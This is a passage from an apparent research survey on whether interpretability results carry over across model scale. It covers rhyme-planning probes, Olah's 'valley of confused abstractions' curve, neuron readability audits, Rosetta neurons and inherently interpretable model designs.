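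An untrained copy of the small model would be a good control here too. If a vector from it steered the large model equally well, the map would be building the concept from the words. Fitting the map on text that does not involve the concept would be another useful control. The smallest source model in the steering experiments above has 0.5 billion parameters, so those experiments provide no evidence about abstract concepts in models the size of Pythia-70M. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion.

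### Planning a rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied whether models writing a rhyming couplet plan the second line's rhyme word at the line break, before they begin that line. They trained probes to predict this word in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In all three families, the accuracy advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the next token grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

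They then replaced activations with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at last word | Replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 37% | 1% |
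| Gemma-3, 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme information at the line break. The other models that rhyme reliably get it from the last word instead. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67 percent and almost zero is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

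In Gemma-3, the line break plays a role in the 27B model but not in the models up to 12B, so results from the smaller models would have wrongly suggested that it plays no role at 27B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the line break plays no role in the 70B Llama model. In Qwen and Llama, the rhyme became easier for probes to read at a position the models do not use, so the probe results would also have been misleading.

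Small models are a better guide to large ones for another kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences where a later word affects an earlier one. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" has an active feature for that word, which makes it write "an" instead of "a". Larger models did this better, but models with 4 to 8 billion parameters already had early forms of the mechanism. In couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, which fits Ma and Rui's results for Qwen.

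### Control over internal states and introspection

Some abilities that sound advanced do not clearly depend on model size. When a model is instructed to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence, its activations represent the word's concept more strongly. In one comparison, this happened in all 14 open models, which ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. There was no clear trend with size, but each model family included too few models to rule one out.

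Large size does not guarantee introspection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have added to their activations. Llama-3.1-405B never did so in 400 trials, although these covered only two concepts.

### Which findings carry over

The findings that have carried over best concern the algorithms for simple tasks, when their components appear in training, and many directions within a model family. Findings about particular heads, the importance of a single neuron, and where a model uses information have carried over poorly. Results about location, such as the best layer for evaluation awareness, need to be tested again at each model size.

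Positive findings also seem to carry over to larger models better than negative ones. A feature that seemed to weaken in a larger Pythia model had probably split into finer ones. But larger models sometimes have mechanisms that smaller ones lack. Pythia-160M has a circuit for the John and Mary task while Pythia-70M does not, and Gemma-3-27B uses the line break while Gemma-3-12B does not. So even if a probe's failure correctly shows that a small model does not encode an abstract property, it gives little reason to expect that a larger model won't.

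## Forecasts of how interpretability will change with scale

Because results at one model size often fail to hold at another, some researchers have tried to forecast how interpretability changes with scale. The best-known forecast is a curve that Chris Olah drew for a talk in about 2017. It shows models becoming harder to interpret as they get stronger, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger explained the reasoning behind the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah was leading interpretability research at OpenAI.

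In this account, very simple models are easy to interpret because people can read their parameters directly, as with the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to interpret. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused concepts that only roughly match the real ones. With more capacity, models can express the real concepts, and interpretability improves again until about human-level performance. Beyond that point, Olah expects models' concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

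In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called it a fairly accurate summary. When asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah guessed that it has abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could still learn them with effort. "Alien" here means increasingly hard to understand, but not impossible. Hubinger thinks the curve's final decline may come from assuming that the human overseer works unaided. With an AI-assisted overseer, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

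### The evidence from image models

The curve came from Olah's impressions of image classifiers, which Olah described in a comment on the blog post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*

| Model | Olah's impression |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no hidden layer | Easy to understand |
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | Very hard |
| Large convolutional networks for digits or small photos | Perhaps slightly easier |
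| AlexNet | Noticeably more interpretable |
| InceptionV1 | More interpretable still |

Olah stressed that these observations were not systematic and that the curve was only a vague intuition. The models also differ in their training data. The first two classify digits and the last two classify photographs. Olah lists this difference as one possible explanation, because small datasets encourage overfitting and overfitted features may be harder to interpret. He also suggests that superposition might decrease in the later models, or that the pattern might be specific to vision. If overfitting is the cause, training a small network on harder data should make it more interpretable without adding capacity.

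Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, found the evidence weak for another reason. A classifier can appear to use human-like concepts even when nobody knows how the network constructs them. Even concepts that are easy to understand may be hard to recover from a network's parameters. People can understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to read those concepts from the brain's wiring.

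In a more systematic study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could interpret nine image models. They found no benefit from larger models or larger datasets.

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early image models, now disputes the valley's best-known example. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that newer architectural techniques raised the share to 99 or 100 percent without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had neurons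 for particular kinds of car.

If Cammarata is right, a small model can fail a probe for a narrow category because it has a coarser concept that groups that category with related ones. A probe for the broader category should then succeed. These are one researcher's judgments about one family of image models, but they conflict with the idea that limited capacity makes concepts confused rather than coarse.

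### Does the valley exist in language models?

Neel Nanda, who led the study that found a linear encoding in Othello-GPT, doubts that the curve applies to language. In an exchange quoted in the blog post on the valley, he points out that tiny image models are hard to interpret, whereas one-layer transformers are easier than large ones.

The post's author replies that this could still fit the curve. One-layer transformers might be on the first peak, with GPT-2 near the bottom of the valley and larger models still in it. This is possible, but it makes the curve very hard to refute, because a rise, a fall or no change would all fit if researchers can decide which models are in the valley after seeing the results. The author also notes that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, so a single scale of model strength may not work for language models.

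Small language models are not uniformly easy to interpret either. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the one-layer language model that Anthropic (2023) studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Whether one-layer models count as interpretable therefore depends on which parts researchers examine.

Olah attributes the difficulty of interpreting language models to superposition. Their features tend to be sparser than those of image models, meaning that each one is absent from more inputs, and sparse features are the easiest to store along overlapping directions. With superposition, a model may have the real concept in a form that is hard to isolate. The original explanation for the valley was instead that the model's abstractions are confused, so it lacks the real concept.

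Another commenter suggested that the curve might reappear if it showed the total amount of a model's capability that people can interpret. People might understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. As models grow, the share that people understand could fall while the amount rises.

### What the curve predicts for probes

The curve describes how well people can understand a model, and Olah did not attach probe scores to it. For a linear probe trained on human labels of an abstract property, such as truth, its reasoning suggests the following:

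| Stage | Expected probe results |
|---|---|
| Simple models | Near the floor set by the wording |
| Confused abstractions | Above the floor on familiar topics, much lower on new ones |
| Crisp abstractions | High on both, with one direction that works across topics |
| Alien abstractions | Level or falling, while the model's own predictions keep improving |

The progression in Llama-2 from clusters based on surface features to a common truth direction fits the middle two rows, but many theories predict that probe scores for truth will rise with model size. The valley would show up as a dip in probe scores, and only for properties that the simplest models already encode. Linear probes for word inflection did well on every model from 110 million parameters upwards, so they show no large dip. But all of those models might be on the same side of the valley, so the test should include much smaller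 ones.

A single probe score also cannot distinguish a confused concept from an alien one. Suppose that probes on two models both classify 80 percent of statements correctly. The first model encodes truth with so much noise that its scores for true and false statements overlap. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their averages are

2 × Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 1.68 standard deviations apart

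where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Two such groups of equal size form a single hump, because separate peaks appear only when the averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. The second model has a sharply defined concept that agrees with the human label on 80 percent of statements. Its scores form two clear clusters, with a fifth of the statements in the "wrong" one. Plotting the scores would therefore reveal more than reporting accuracy alone. Researchers could then examine the misclassified statements for a rule that the model follows and people do not.

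### Readable neurons, but more of them

Superposition is a reason to expect larger models to be harder to interpret. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, individual neurons may respond to mixtures of unrelated things, as Anthropic described in 2023. Several studies from 2026 suggest that such mixtures are less common than researchers had thought. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce.

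Cammarata makes the strongest claim. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of functions to gradual growth. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

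Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata also mentions similar results in models with trillions of parameters. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Short descriptions of that model's neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. All these researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

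In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in seemingly unrelated text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

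Cammarata's main audit and the Anthropic example concern language models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Neither shows whether neurons become easier or harder to read as models grow. Testing this would require running the same audit on small and large models from one family, such as every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

A response by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, does compare sizes, but it measures how many neurons matter rather than how readable they are. The group tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and found how many the model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The last column below converts their results to a common scale:

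| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Approximate growth per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 4.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 3.7 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.7 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.8 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smaller model to 21.5 percent in the larger one, while the number needed rose twentyfold. This is the pattern the commenter on Olah's curve had in mind. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, someone who wants to explain a whole prediction has far more neurons to examine in the larger model.

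The exact growth is uncertain because the same percentage rise in loss means different things at different model sizes. Lucius Bushnaq argues that a large model can lose far more of its internal structure than a small one before its output changes by a given amount. If so, the test undercounts the neurons that matter in large models. But large models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise is a smaller absolute increase for them, which raises the count.

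A linear probe doesn't require reading neurons one by one, but crowding could still affect it. Gemma 3's width grows only from 640 to 5,376 over this range, so the number of needed neurons per dimension rises from about 22 to 53. If their outputs pointed in random directions with equal strength, interference with a probe would be about 1.6 times as large in the 27B model. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, a wider model had less interference because the number of active features stayed fixed. The random-direction estimate is probably too pessimistic, since neurons often add related information, but it does show that greater width helps a probe only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width.

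### Convergence on shared concepts

Another expectation is that better models converge on the same concepts because they learn from the same world. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* using "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other.

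The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches, R, followed a power law in the number of neurons, N:

R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. At these exponents, they would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, but the share of all neurons that are Rosetta neurons would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend with size, so having more neurons cannot explain the growth.

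Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, meaning their outputs favoured fewer tokens, while other neurons stayed unselective. In larger Pythia models, Rosetta neurons responded increasingly to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript functions among code in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a division of limited capacity. They rank features by importance, so that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. A network then chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature, s_r, to maximise

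Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a blurred feature clearer is worth more than perfecting one that is already clear. At the best allocation, further isolation has the same marginal value for every feature that receives any, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Larger networks therefore isolate more features, though the number of features grows more slowly than the network, and the features that smaller networks already isolate become cleaner. When 1/β is between 0.5 and 0.7, isolating features twice as far down the ranking takes 2.7 to 4 times as many neurons.

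A valley would contradict this theory. As N increases, a given feature stays mixed with others until the cutoff reaches it, and then becomes steadily less mixed. An abstract property that helps little with prediction would have a low rank and become isolated only in large models. A linear probe might still find the property in smaller models, because it can combine many neurons and does not need one dedicated to the property.

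The results support both optimism and pessimism about interpreting larger models, since the shared neurons become clearer with scale but the unselective majority grows faster. Neurons that match between models also do not necessarily represent human concepts. If two superhuman models learned the same concept unfamiliar to people, their neurons for it would match just as well.

### Training design

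Interpretability may also depend more on how developers build a model than on its size, as Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which tested models designed to be interpretable. They work at Guide Labs, which develops such models, including the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, so they have an interest in the outcome.

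Their design inserts a concept module just before the model's output. The module splits the final activation into a weighted combination of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a combination of unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training, and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, keeping labelled and unlabelled concepts separate, and making the remainder small.

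The researchers trained ordinary and interpretable versions of two kinds of language model over a thousandfold range of computation. They measured interpretability in four ways:

| Metric | What it measures | Trained for directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model detects the right concepts in new text | Yes |
| Concept independence loss | Whether labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information | Yes |
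| Concept contribution | How much of a token's score comes from concepts rather than the remainder | Yes, indirectly |
| Known concept alignment | Whether the tokens a concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model | No |

All four improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concept module lowers performance only slightly, and that this reduction does not grow with scale.

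The improvement in the first three metrics is not surprising, because larger models generally get better at what developers train them to do. Concept contribution can also be high when people understand little of the prediction. If k, u and e are the contributions of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and the remainder, the metric is

(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |e|)

It equals 0.9 when k = 1, u = 8 and e = 1, although labelled concepts contribute only a tenth of the total. Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four because nothing in training directly links a concept's label to the tokens it promotes.

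These experiments show that interpretability can improve with scale when developers design for it. They do not show that design matters more than size, because ordinary models have no concept module and so cannot be scored on these metrics. They also provide little evidence about ordinary small models, which are not trained on concept labels. A direct comparison would train the same linear probes on the ordinary and interpretable versions at every size, using properties absent from the labelled concepts. If the small interpretable models then matched much larger ordinary ones, design would be producing results that researchers usually attribute to scale.
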